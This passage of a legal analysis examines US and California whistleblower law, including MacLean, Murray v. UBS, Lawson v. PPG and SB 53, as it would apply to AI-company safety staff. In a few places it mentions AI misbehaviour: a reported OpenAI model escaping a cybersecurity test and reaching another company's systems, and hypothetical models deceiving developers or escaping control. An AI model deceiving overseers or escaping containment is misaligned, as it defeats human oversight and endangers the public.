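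MacLean's warning is strong on the three factors. It identified a particular change that was about to take effect, and a hijacking could have killed hundreds of people. The chance of an attack on any one flight was small, but the recent briefing made the danger more than speculative. The government defended the firing by relying on an exception in the Act for disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", not by arguing that he was wrong about the risk.

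In January 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two. According to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean*, the Court held that the exception does not apply to an agency's regulations, and that the statute authorising these regulations did not itself prohibit the disclosure. If the exception had covered regulations, an agency could have removed its employees' protection by writing a secrecy rule. AI companies also have confidentiality rules, and a whistleblower law that exempted disclosures barred by those rules would protect very little.

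The contributing-factor rule hardly mattered in MacLean's case. The TSA had fired him for the disclosure itself, so the causal link was obvious, and the agency had no other charge to support a same-action defence. It took MacLean nine years to establish that whistleblower law covered his disclosure. MacLean (2015) told a Senate committee that after the Supreme Court's ruling an administrative judge said he could not sustain "the sole charge" and saw no need to continue the hearing. The Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent, then reinstated MacLean. Government Executive's *Air Marshal Whistleblower Wins Job Restoration With Back Pay* (2015) reported that in November 2015 the judge ordered back pay with interest. The TSA fired MacLean again in 2019 over other allegations, including inappropriate posts on a message board for air marshals.

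### A warning about an AI model

If the evaluator worked for a federal agency that tests AI models, the Act would cover her, but her bare complaint about shortened tests would face the same difficulty as in New York. Like Chambers's remark about 12-hour shifts, it identifies a possible cause of harm without showing what harm is likely to follow.

The stronger version of her claim, in which completed tests had shown that the model could help someone make a weapon, does better on the three factors. If the release was two weeks away, the test results would support likelihood, the release date would support timing, and the potential deaths would make the danger substantial. She could also make the body-armour designer's argument by showing that the company had tested its safeguards only against attacks much weaker than those already in use.

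Predictions about a model's future behaviour are harder to fit within the Act. An employee may fear that a more capable successor will deceive its developers or escape their control. The harm could be enormous, but its timing is unknown, it depends on developments that have not happened, and experts dispute its probability. An employee might reasonably think that a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe is worth reporting, but a court could call the same warning speculative. In her favour, the Act requires only that a disinterested observer who knew the same facts could reasonably share her belief, and in *Chambers* the employee's expertise counted towards this.

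Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test through a software vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They ask how well the law would have protected an employee who warned of this beforehand. Even under the federal Act's wording, the employee would have struggled to be specific, because nobody yet knew about the vulnerability. Evidence that the model was good at finding such flaws, or that the test environment was poorly isolated, would have helped. The same warning is easier to protect now that the harm has happened once, though it would have been more useful before.

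Employees with strong data may have another option. A fellow at the Department of Veterans Affairs found that an AI tool meant to speed up disability claims made wrong predictions. Santiago (2026), in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, reports that the fellow's analysis of 716,000 claims showed the tool slowed them by five days on average. The department repackaged the tool without changing the underlying model, and removed him in July 2021, the same month it withdrew the tool. In September 2026 the Federal Circuit held that he had plausibly alleged gross mismanagement. He met the "not debatable" standard at this early stage because he had measured the failure, which someone predicting a model's future behaviour usually cannot do. The ruling revives an appeal that the Board had dismissed for lack of jurisdiction, but it does not decide why the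 department removed him more than five years earlier.

### The Board in 2025 and 2026

The Act's protection also depends on the Board, which hears the claims. The Board needs two members to decide appeals, and it had too few from January 2017 to March 2022 and again for several months of 2025. Wagner (2026), in *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*, reported in July that four new regulations would move several types of appeal from the Board to the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, which answers to the president.

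A more serious threat comes from "Article II" firings, in which the administration claims that the Constitution lets the president dismiss employees despite civil-service laws. Raw Story's *'Like a thunderbolt'* (2026) described a White House campaign to pressure the Board, which ended in a ruling that could greatly expand this power. If that account is accurate, it casts doubt on the Board's independence. The courts have not settled whether these firings are lawful. Wagner's *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* (2026) reported that the full Federal Circuit will hear a challenge to them. Wagner's *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (2026) reported that a judge let a fired immigration judge's case proceed in December. These disputes are about the president's power to fire, but a broad ruling for the administration could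 let an agency avoid the contributing-factor rule altogether.

Some employees are already trying to avoid the Board. Liz Oyer, whom the Justice Department fired as pardon attorney in 2025 after she refused to recommend restoring the actor Mel Gibson's gun rights, called the Board "a dead end" and sued for reinstatement (Wagner, 2026, *Former pardon atty calls MSPB ‘a dead end,’ sues for reinstatement*). A bill from Virginia Democrats would let federal whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplined them for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. The administration was considering a large expansion of such agreements (Wagner, 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*). A law for AI company staff could adopt the Act's burden of proof and its protection for reports of danger without sending their cases to the Board.

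## Sarbanes-Oxley and the meaning of "contributing factor" in Murray v. UBS

Congress also extended the contributing-factor rule to private-sector employees one industry at a time, covering nuclear workers in 1992, aviation workers in 2000 and staff of publicly traded companies in 2002. Unlike federal employees, some of these employees can take their claims to a jury, and the judge must then explain to the jurors in plain words what a contributing factor is. The bank UBS and an analyst it had dismissed argued over that explanation for more than eight years.

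### How the rule reached private employers

The nuclear statute, part of the Energy Reorganization Act, sets out the employee's burden and the employer's defence in much the same words as the Whistleblower Protection Act. So does the aviation statute, AIR21, which protects people who report violations of federal air safety rules. When Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, it adopted AIR21's burden of proof by reference to 49 U.S.C. 42121(b). Laws on railways, trucking, antitrust, tax and money laundering do the same, as does the federal AI whistleblower bill. Anand, Karlan and colleagues, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, count at least a dozen statutes that use the two-part framework.

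Section 42121(b) applies that framework twice, first to screen complaints and then to decide them. The Labor Department must dismiss a complaint without investigating unless the employee makes an initial showing that the report was a contributing factor in the adverse action. It also cannot investigate if the employer proves the same-action defence by clear and convincing evidence. When the department decides a case, it can find a violation only if the employee proves that the report was a contributing factor, and it cannot order a remedy if the employer proves its defence by clear and convincing evidence.

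The section does not define "contributing factor". It also lacks the Whistleblower Protection Act's knowledge-and-timing test. Both omissions mattered in the UBS case.

A Sarbanes-Oxley claim starts at the Labor Department, where OSHA investigates. Either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, and appeal first to the department's Administrative Review Board and then to a federal appeals court. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, the employee can sue in a federal trial court, which hears the case from the beginning. Trevor Murray, the UBS analyst, complained to the department in August 2012 and sued in federal court in Manhattan after it took no action.

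### Murray's complaint and dismissal

Murray joined UBS in 2011 to write research on commercial mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds backed by loans on offices, shops and other business property. Federal securities rules required him to certify that his reports were independent and reflected his own views. According to Anand and colleagues, who represented him, the head of the trading desk asked for an article that would ease investors' concerns, told Murray to clear his research with the desk, and complained that one report was "too bearish".

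In December 2011 Murray told his supervisor, Michael Schumacher, that this pressure was unethical and illegal. Schumacher replied that he must not alienate the traders. In January Murray said the situation was getting worse, and Schumacher told him to write what the business wanted. Two days earlier, Schumacher had suggested to his own boss that UBS either let Murray go or move him to the trading desk, where the independence rules would not apply. Schumacher had recently given Murray a strong performance review. The desk would not take Murray, and UBS dismissed him about a month after his second complaint.

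The bank's lawyers, Scalia, Hungar and colleagues, give a different account in *Brief in Opposition*. They say UBS was cutting costs after losing $2 billion on a London trading desk. An executive, Lawrence Hatheway, had to eliminate seven positions and included the group's only post for research on these bonds, which UBS considered "nice to have" but unnecessary. In their account, Schumacher opposed the cut and proposed the transfer to save Murray's job. UBS never argued that Murray's work was poor.

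The proposed transfer fits both accounts. Schumacher might have wanted to free the bank from an analyst who insisted on independence, or to keep a good analyst employed, or both. Judge Katherine Polk Failla, who presided over the trial, called the case one of the closest she had seen.

### The verdict and the demand for retaliatory intent

Failla told the jurors that Murray's report was a contributing factor if, alone or with other factors, it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. Senator Levin and the other sponsors of the Whistleblower Protection Act had used nearly the same words in 1989. During deliberations, the jurors asked whether "UBS" meant only the person who made the final decision, or also people who had contributed to it, perhaps just by not fighting for Murray. Failla replied that the term could mean any of them, depending on the facts, and told the jurors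 to consider whether anyone who knew of the report had affected the decision because of that report.

According to Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al*, a jury found for Murray in December 2017. The jury awarded him $903,300. Three years later the court ordered UBS to pay $1.77 million towards his legal costs, about half of what his lawyers had requested.

In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, set the verdict aside because Failla had not told the jury that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent. The court based that requirement on the word "discriminate" in Sarbanes-Oxley, which forbids a company to discriminate against an employee because of a protected report.

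The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in February 2024. According to the summary of the opinion in Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), to discriminate is to treat someone differently, so an employer that treats a whistleblower worse because of the report has discriminated, whether or not it felt any hostility. An employee can use proof of hostility to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but can also show this in other ways. UBS argued that without an intent requirement, innocent employers would be liable for legitimate decisions. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered that the same-action defence protects them, and that Congress had deliberately given employers less protection here than under a motivating-factor test.

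JD Supra, a legal news site, gives an example of an excuse that the ruling excludes. Even if UBS had believed that Murray would be happier in a role without securities rules, his complaint would still have contributed to the decision. Safety staff could easily face similar well-meant treatment. A manager might like an evaluator and have no wish to punish her, but move her off launch reviews because the arguments are wearing everyone out. If the move were harmful enough to count as an adverse action, a statute with this rule would not require her to prove that he meant to punish her.

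The Court did not decide whether Failla's instruction had defined "contributing factor" correctly, because that question was outside the appeal it had agreed to hear. It did describe such a factor as one with "a share in bringing about" a result. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, wrote in a separate opinion that the report must still have played some role in the employer's thinking. UBS later relied on that opinion.

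### "Tended to affect in any way"

UBS took its objection to the instruction back to the Second Circuit and won by two votes to one in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (February 2025). Judge Michael Park objected to the phrase "tended to affect in any way." He reasoned that "tended to" might let jurors find for Murray because whistleblowing generally gets people dismissed, without finding that it got him dismissed. "Affect in any way" might also include effects that made the dismissal no more likely. For example, if a whistleblower's report leads a company to consult a lawyer before dismissing him, the report has affected the process but has not necessarily made the dismissal more likely. Park held that a contributing factor must "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal.

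Judge Myrna Pérez dissented because she thought no reasonable juror would make either mistake. The disputed phrase was six words in a charge of more than 5,700, and the instruction referred to UBS's decision to dismiss Murray, not to dismissals in general. Murray had offered no evidence about what usually happens to whistleblowers, and neither side had told the jurors that a change in the manner of his dismissal would be enough. She thought the jurors' note proved that they understood the question, since it asked who took part in the decision.

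Pérez seems right about "tended to". Park's objection to "affect in any way" is harder to dismiss, because the trial record contained evidence of an effect that did Murray no harm. A UBS personnel manager testified that after a complaint of unlawful conduct, the bank would probably put off a dismissal until it had investigated. Scalia and colleagues argue that jurors could have found that Murray's report merely delayed his dismissal, or led Schumacher to look for another job for him, and that either would count as an effect "in any way". There is no evidence that jurors reasoned this way, but Park asked only whether they might have, and in such a close case he would not assume that the wording made no difference.

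Murray also relied on the jury's rejection of UBS's same-action defence. The jurors found only that UBS had not met its high standard of proof, and they could have done so even if they thought the bank would probably have cut his job anyway. Park made this point, which is also the reasoning of *Nassar*. Anand and colleagues therefore overstate the verdict when they describe it as a finding that UBS would not have dismissed Murray if he had stayed silent.

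Neither side had been consistent about the phrase. Murray's lawyers had once told Failla that "tended to affect in any way" misstated the law, and UBS had itself earlier proposed the words "affect in any way."

Because of the ruling, UBS did not have to pay the award or the legal costs, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Murray asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case again, and it refused on 24 November 2025. Failla ordered a full retrial on 19 February 2026, but it never took place. Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower* (2026) reported in March that the parties had agreed to settle, and Failla dismissed the case, 14 years after Murray lost his job.

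### How far the courts disagree

Anand and colleagues count eight federal appeals courts that define "contributing factor" in section 42121(b) as Failla did, with only the Second Circuit differing. The Seventh Circuit uses the same definition for the nuclear statute, and the Federal Circuit uses it for the Whistleblower Protection Act. The Labor Department has used it for decades.

UBS's lawyers said there was no real conflict. In almost all of those cases, the appeals court was reviewing a summary judgment or an agency's decision, and Scalia and colleagues argue that legal shorthand suitable for judges can mislead jurors. They add that many of the opinions recited the phrase only in passing, and that all of them came before the Supreme Court's 2024 decision. They also note that the Labor Department's own review board takes the phrase to mean that the report must have played some role in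 the adverse action, which is close to Park's definition.

This argument has some merit, but the 2024 decision has not persuaded the other courts. *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (Anand, Karlan and colleagues) cites 2025 rulings in which the Fourth and Ninth Circuits discussed or cited that decision and kept the older definition. Trial judges elsewhere have also used the phrase in jury instructions. Park also disagreed about the law itself, beyond his concern that jurors might misunderstand the phrase. In a footnote, he doubted that it was correct "in any sense" under Sarbanes-Oxley.

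The rule that applies to an AI company employee may therefore depend on geography. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, uses the broader wording. The Second Circuit covers New York and, because of Wall Street, hears about a fifth of Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower cases. After a final decision by the Labor Department, the losing side can appeal either where the violation occurred or where the employee lived at the time. If an engineer works in Manhattan and lives in New Jersey, the losing side could have a choice of two appeals courts.

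### Whether the wording would change a verdict

UBS's lawyers wanted a narrower definition than the one Park adopted. Drawing on Alito's opinion, they argued that the report must be "a reason for the adverse decision". Murray's lawyers replied that this would bring back the motivating-factor test, which Congress had meant to replace. In their view, it is enough that the report set off events that led to the dismissal, even if it was not among the employer's reasons.

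An example from UBS's side shows most clearly how these definitions differ. An employee named Sarah does specialised work for a single customer. She reports a fraud, and her employer thanks her. When the customer learns of the fraud, it ends the relationship, and the employer dismisses Sarah because she has no work left. The table applies each definition to her case and to two others.

| What the report did | "Tends to affect in any way" | "Cause or help cause" (Park) | "A reason" for the decision (UBS) |
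|---|---|---|---|
| It angered the manager, who also had a lawful ground for the dismissal | Contributing factor | Contributing factor | Contributing factor |
| It led the customer to leave, so that Sarah had no work | Contributing factor | Probably a contributing factor | Not a contributing factor |
| It only delayed a dismissal that the company had already planned | Arguably a contributing factor | Not a contributing factor | Not a contributing factor |

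The hypothetical evaluator, whose manager had both motives, meets any of the three definitions.

Sarah would probably lose under all three definitions. Anand and colleagues concede that her employer would likely prove its same-action defence, because it would also have dismissed her if the customer had left for some other reason. The definition determines whether the employer has to prove that defence, which matters more when its explanation is doubtful. If an AI company closed its evaluation team after a critical report and said that a client had cancelled a contract, the company would have to prove that explanation under the broader definition, whereas under UBS's definition the evaluator would have to show that the managers had the report in mind when they made the decision.

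The wording could most clearly have changed Murray's verdict if jurors thought his report might only have delayed his dismissal. Suppose they thought it 60 per cent likely that the report only delayed a dismissal UBS had already planned, and 40 per cent likely that it helped to cause the dismissal. Under Park's definition, Murray loses because he has not shown that the report probably helped to cause the dismissal. If the jurors took "affect in any way" to include a delay, he meets his burden. UBS then loses, because 60 per cent is not clear and convincing proof that it would have dismissed him anyway. The broad wording can therefore decide a close case, but only if jurors count a delay as an effect, which Pérez thought no reasonable juror would do.

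About 1,000 complaints a year fall under statutes with this framework, and Scalia and colleagues estimate that perhaps ten a year require a judge to instruct a jury on it. The estimate is rough because they base it on the share of civil-rights employment cases that reached trial in a recent year, which was 1 per cent, but the true number is unlikely to be large.

Timing is likely to matter in many more cases, because judges also consider it at summary judgment and the Labor Department considers it when screening complaints. In a footnote distinguishing section 42121(b) from the Whistleblower Protection Act, Park called the older Act's requirement "broader" and cited its knowledge-and-timing sentence. Murray's lawyers concluded that employees in the Second Circuit, unlike those in most other circuits, can no longer prove a contributing factor by knowledge and timing alone. UBS's lawyers answered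 that the footnote did not decide that question. They also argued that the Fifth and Eighth Circuits, which use the broad definition, have said that timing alone is not enough. Murray's side disputes that reading of both courts. Park's footnote does not settle the point, but employers in New York will cite it.

Murray's lawyers say that knowledge and timing are normally enough in the Eighth Circuit, but even there they are not enough if something happened between the report and the dismissal that independently justified the dismissal. The Fourth Circuit takes a similar view. If the evaluator had no evidence of her manager's anger, she would have only his knowledge of the report and a gap of six weeks, and the company would point to the file she sent during those weeks. She could lose before the company had to prove anything. A bill that borrows section 42121(b) for AI staff could avoid the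 dispute by also copying the knowledge-and-timing test that protects government employees, and by defining "contributing factor".

### What Sarbanes-Oxley covers

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be criminal fraud or a violation of securities law. It applies to publicly traded companies and, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to revive UBS retaliation lawsuit* (2025), to their contractors. It does not cover a privately held AI company that does no contract work for a publicly traded one.

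Working for a public company would not be enough to protect the evaluator, because cutting tests short is neither fraud nor a securities violation, however dangerous the model may be. If the company had told investors that it completes those tests before every release, she could report that it was misleading them about a risk to its business. She would need only a reasonable belief that this broke the law. But she would have to know what the company had told investors, which an evaluator may have no reason to read, and she would have to complain specifically that it had misled them. If she warned only that the model was unsafe, the company could say that she had never reported a fraud.

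Murray's complaint met this requirement because it concerned deception. He objected that the traders wanted research written to suit them, even though he would have to certify it as independent. If he had told Schumacher only that the bonds were too risky to sell, Sarbanes-Oxley would probably not have protected him, even if he had been right.

The Act also gives AI companies an awkward incentive to tell investors little about safety. If a company makes detailed safety promises to investors, its staff can report those promises as false. They have very little to report if the company says only that it takes safety seriously, and nothing if it doesn't mention safety at all.

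AIR21 has a similar limit, since it protects reports that someone has broken an aviation safety rule. That works fairly well for an aircraft mechanic, who has many rules to cite, but the evaluator has no comparable rules.

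## California's general whistleblower law and SB 53

California's general whistleblower law covers more subjects than Sarbanes-Oxley or AIR21. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees who report a violation of any state or federal statute, or of any local, state or federal rule. Section 1102.6 applies the contributing-factor rule to their claims. Neither section helps an employee who reports a danger that doesn't involve a violation of the law. In 2025 the state partly filled that gap with SB 53, a frontier AI statute whose whistleblower provisions copy the burden of proof in section 1102.6.

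*Lawson v. PPG*, the leading case on section 1102.6, is also the closest thing to a direct comparison of the pretext test and the contributing-factor rule on the same facts.

### Lawson's case under both rules

Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in Lowe's home-improvement stores in Southern California. PPG judged him on his sales and on "market walks", in which a manager followed him around a store and scored his work. According to Lawson, his supervisor, Clarence Moore, told him in spring 2017 to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour. Lowe's would then have to sell the paint at a deep discount, and PPG would avoid buying back unsold stock. Lawson told Moore he would not do it and made two anonymous complaints to PPG's ethics hotline. PPG investigated and told Moore to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Later that year it fired Lawson for failing a performance improvement plan.

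PPG supported its stated reason with documents showing that Lawson often missed his sales targets and that his market-walk scores had fallen. A federal trial court applied the pretext test, found too little evidence that the stated reason was a pretext, and ended the case without a trial. The Ninth Circuit thought the appeal depended on which test applied, so it asked the California Supreme Court to decide that question.

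The state legislature enacted section 1102.6 in 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, but some courts kept using the pretext test without mentioning the statute. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022), the California Supreme Court unanimously held that section 1102.6 applies instead. Under the pretext test, courts look for the one true reason for a dismissal, whereas under the statute an employee can win even if the employer also had a genuine lawful reason.

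PPG argued that judges should at least keep the pretext test for summary judgment, to stop meritless claims from reaching trial. Kruger replied that employees would then have to show that retaliation was in effect the only factor in order to reach trial, even though at trial they need only show that it was one of several. An employer with a strong case could still ask for summary judgment on its same-action defence.

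PPG did so and won again, so Lawson had lost under both rules. In November 2022 Judge James Selna accepted that a jury could find retaliation had contributed to the firing. But he ruled that PPG had shown legitimate reasons for it by clear and convincing evidence, including poor results from before the hotline complaints, according to Bloomberg Law's *PPG Wins Retaliation Suit Despite Worker-Friendly Proof Standard* (2022).

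The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2024). Moore had scored the market walks, put Lawson on the improvement plan and asked PPG to fire him. The trial court had relied on Moore's testimony despite good reasons to doubt it. Moore denied knowing about the mis-tinting, but PPG's investigators found that he had directed it. He also denied asking for Lawson's dismissal, but an email showed that he had.

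The appeals court also held that PPG had to prove it *would* have fired Lawson without his refusal, not just that it *could* have. Lawson missed the passing score on his plan by only four points. Moore had often given him zero for partly completed tasks and had skipped the coaching meetings that company policy required. PPG offered no evidence that it normally fired people for low market-walk scores. As in the federal *Carr* test, the lack of comparable employees counted against the employer.

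A jury found for Lawson in May 2025, nearly eight years after PPG fired him, and awarded him $20,000 in back pay and $2 million for emotional harm. PPG asked the trial court to overturn the verdict or cut the award. The Central District of California's *Tentative Order Regarding Defendant’s Motion for Judgement as a Matter of Law* denied both requests.

The change of rule clearly helped Lawson, but its effect is hard to isolate. Testimony contradicted by an email is classic evidence of pretext, and another judge might have let a jury hear the case under the older test. The jury also upheld a separate claim for wrongful termination, on which Lawson had to prove that his refusal was a "substantial motivating reason" for the firing, a stricter standard than contributing factor but less strict than but-for cause. He therefore may not have needed the lighter burden once he was before a jury. The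 rule probably helped him mainly by getting him a trial.

### Two limits on the California rule

Kruger agreed with PPG that an employee must prove retaliatory intent. The wording of section 1102.6 supports this, because the test is whether the forbidden retaliation, rather than the report, contributed to the adverse action. Two years later the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Murray* that Sarbanes-Oxley requires no such proof. California courts may come to read California's statute the same way. Until they do, an evaluator whose well-meaning manager moves her off launch reviews to end the arguments might meet the federal test but not California's. SB 53 uses the same wording as section 1102.6, so it raises the same difficulty.

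An employee can also prove retaliation and still receive nothing. In the case summarised in Proskauer's *Lampkin v. County of Los Angeles* (2025), Lampkin convinced the jury that retaliation had contributed to the county's treatment of him, but the county proved its same-action defence and the jury awarded no damages. The trial judge awarded him $450,000 in legal fees and costs, but the appeals court reversed that award because he had not brought a "successful" action. SB 53 also allows fees only for a successful action. Lawyers paid from the winnings or from court-awarded fees therefore have to consider the same-action defence before taking a case.

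### The 90-day presumption in SB 497

Since January 2024, SB 497 has made the causal link easier to prove in some California cases. If an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of certain protected acts, the law presumes that the employee's claim is right unless the employer rebuts the presumption.

LegiScan's text of SB 497, *Protected employee conduct* (2023), puts the presumption in section 1197.5, on equal pay, and section 98.6, which forbids retaliation for using various Labor Code rights. SB 497 also amended section 1102.5, but it added no presumption there and instead changed the rules on the civil penalty for retaliation, which is at most $10,000. The penalty now goes to the employee and applies to every kind of employer, not only corporations and limited liability companies. The Labor Commissioner must consider how serious the violation was when setting it.

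A whistleblower can probably still use the presumption by suing under section 98.6, because that section covers conduct described in the chapter of the Labor Code that contains section 1102.5. The law firm LCW also reads section 98.6 as covering some whistleblowing under section 1102.5. SB 53 is less clearly covered, because its whistleblower provisions form a new chapter that section 98.6 does not list. An employee could rely on section 98.6's reference to "any rights afforded them". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023) takes this phrase to mean any right under the Labor Code, but a company would have a reasonable argument against that reading.

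The effect of the presumption is also uncertain. Senator Smallwood-Cuevas, who wrote the bill, said that the state had dismissed just over 90 per cent of retaliation claims filed with its Labor Commissioner, largely because workers had to prove the employer's motive. She said the bill would shift that burden to employers. The committee's analysis describes a much smaller change. The employee would have to show only that the employer knew of the protected activity and took adverse action within 90 days. If the employer then offered evidence of a lawful reason, the employee would have to prove that the reason was a pretext. The bill would therefore remove little more than the first step of the pretext test, which is already easy to meet.

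However, the analysis is not a reliable guide. It treats the pretext test as the general framework without mentioning that *Lawson* had rejected it for whistleblowers the year before. It also states that section 1102.5 already had a 90-day presumption, but the text reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) contains none. If a court combined the presumption with section 1102.6, the employer might have to go straight to proving its same-action defence by clear and convincing evidence.

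The California Chamber of Commerce and other employers' groups opposed the presumption because courts already consider timing. They pointed out that when punishment soon follows a report, a pay rise or promotion in between can weaken the inference of retaliation. An employer could still use such evidence to rebut the presumption.

The evaluator in the invented case was fired after six weeks, well within the 90 days. The time limit could fail other employees, because an employer can avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91 to retaliate. PPG, for example, fired Lawson nearly five months after he told Moore he would not mis-tint paint, which is too late for the presumption. But Moore had asked for the improvement plan the day after that conversation, so Lawson could have argued that the plan itself was an adverse action within the period.

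### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53's whistleblower provisions, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, took effect in January 2026. They apply to "frontier developers", which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is almost a year old, and more developers probably qualify now.

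At such a company, the new provisions protect only a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that causes death, injury or loss of property. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

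It is unclear how many employees the definition covers. LawAI notes that security staff help prevent the theft of model weights, so a broad reading could cover much of a company's workforce. A narrow reading might cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. The hypothetical evaluator, who tests models for dangerous abilities, should qualify on either reading. An engineer who trains models and notices that someone has switched off a safeguard might not, and would have to decide whether to report it before any court has settled the definition. Contractors are not covered unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees.

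### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, nearly the same phrase as in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act. But under SB 53 the danger must also result from a "catastrophic risk", which has several parts:

- The risk must be foreseeable and material.
- It must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
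- In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

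The threshold concerns how bad the harm could be, so an employee does not have to show that 50 deaths are likely, but the employee still has to estimate the size of a harm that has never happened. The limits on how the harm occurs may exclude more reports than the death threshold does. LawAI notes that a cyberattack falls outside the definition if a person directs the model to carry it out, however much damage it does. Many separate deaths caused by one model over several months might not count either, because they would not arise from a single incident.

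If the evaluator's completed tests showed that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and the company planned to release it anyway, her warning would fit the definition well. Her original complaint, that the company cut the tests short, fits it badly because she has to connect a gap in the company's knowledge first to one of the listed kinds of harm, then to a disaster of the required size, and finally to a specific danger. She would not need the second step under New York's law, which does not require a disaster of a minimum size.

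SB 53's whistleblower provisions refer to any "foundation model", a general-purpose model of any size, whereas its rules on published safety documents deal with frontier models. A warning about a smaller model can therefore qualify for protection if the model's developer has trained a frontier model at some point.

### Who may receive a report

Section 1107.1 protects disclosures to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The evaluator's report to her head of safety should qualify, but telling a journalist or an outside tester would not.

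A more surprising omission is California's Office of Emergency Services. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the Office, and it must also accept incident reports from the public. But if a covered employee warns the Office of a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law, the employee has not reported to a protected recipient. The same warning would be protected if the employee gave it to a federal agency, even one with no responsibility for AI.

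Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report anonymously within the company. The company must update the reporter on its investigation every month. It must also share reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter, but not with any officer or director accused in the report. An employee can use the channel with only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or violation, but section 1107.1 protects the employee against retaliation only if there is "reasonable cause" for the belief. LawAI notes that an honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under that section.

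Anonymity also makes retaliation harder to prove. PPG said that nobody involved in firing Lawson knew who had made the hotline complaints, and his case rested mainly on a three-minute phone call in which he told Moore that he would not mis-tint paint. A member of a small evaluation team who reports anonymously may be easy to identify from the contents of the report, but if she were fired, she would have to prove that someone had identified her. A signed report to a manager may put an employee who expects retaliation in a stronger legal position, but it is also the kind of report most likely to provoke retaliation.

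### A light burden and an early remedy

The burden of proof is the simplest part of SB 53 because section 1107.1(g) applies the contributing-factor rule. Under that rule, sending the file to an outside tester would not by itself defeat the evaluator's claim.

SB 53 also lets a covered employee ask for a temporary court order before trial, which could return the employee to work. The employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on colleagues. The order stays in force during an appeal. Because Lawson's case lasted eight years and Chambers's seven, such an order may help a safety researcher more than any refinement of the burden of proof. However, it would not stop a company from dismissing the researcher for unrelated conduct, and the evaluator's employer would certainly say that the file was unrelated.

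The main differences in coverage between the general law and SB 53 are these:

| | General law (section 1102.5) | SB 53 (section 1107.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Any employee | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | A violation of any statute, rule or regulation | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's safety and transparency rules |
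| Outside recipients | Any government or law enforcement agency | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
| Exception for trade secrets | Yes | None in the text |
| Burden of proof | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence | The same |

Section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets. This exception could matter a lot at an AI company, because evidence of a dangerous capability is often confidential. SB 53 has no such exception and forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected disclosure.

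A large frontier developer that breaks SB 53's safety and transparency rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it retaliates against the employee who reported the violation, the civil penalty is at most $10,000, although the employee can also sue. LawAI thinks $10,000 will not deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

### Why the protection is so narrow

SB 1047, a broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have protected employees whether or not they had safety duties. It also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. SB 53 leaves out the contractors and advisers, and it protects reports of lawful dangers only when covered employees make them.

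In its findings for SB 53, the legislature says it restricted the law to frontier developers to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and that those companies may need legislation later. It gives no reason there for protecting only some of a frontier developer's staff.

The best argument for that restriction comes from LawAI, which otherwise criticises it. Employees whose job is to deal with serious incidents are likely to be the best judges of a risk, so their reports should be better informed. That would justify giving their reports more weight, but it is a weak reason to let a company fire everyone else for speaking up. People outside the safety team may be the only ones who know that a safeguard has failed or that the safety team received incomplete data.

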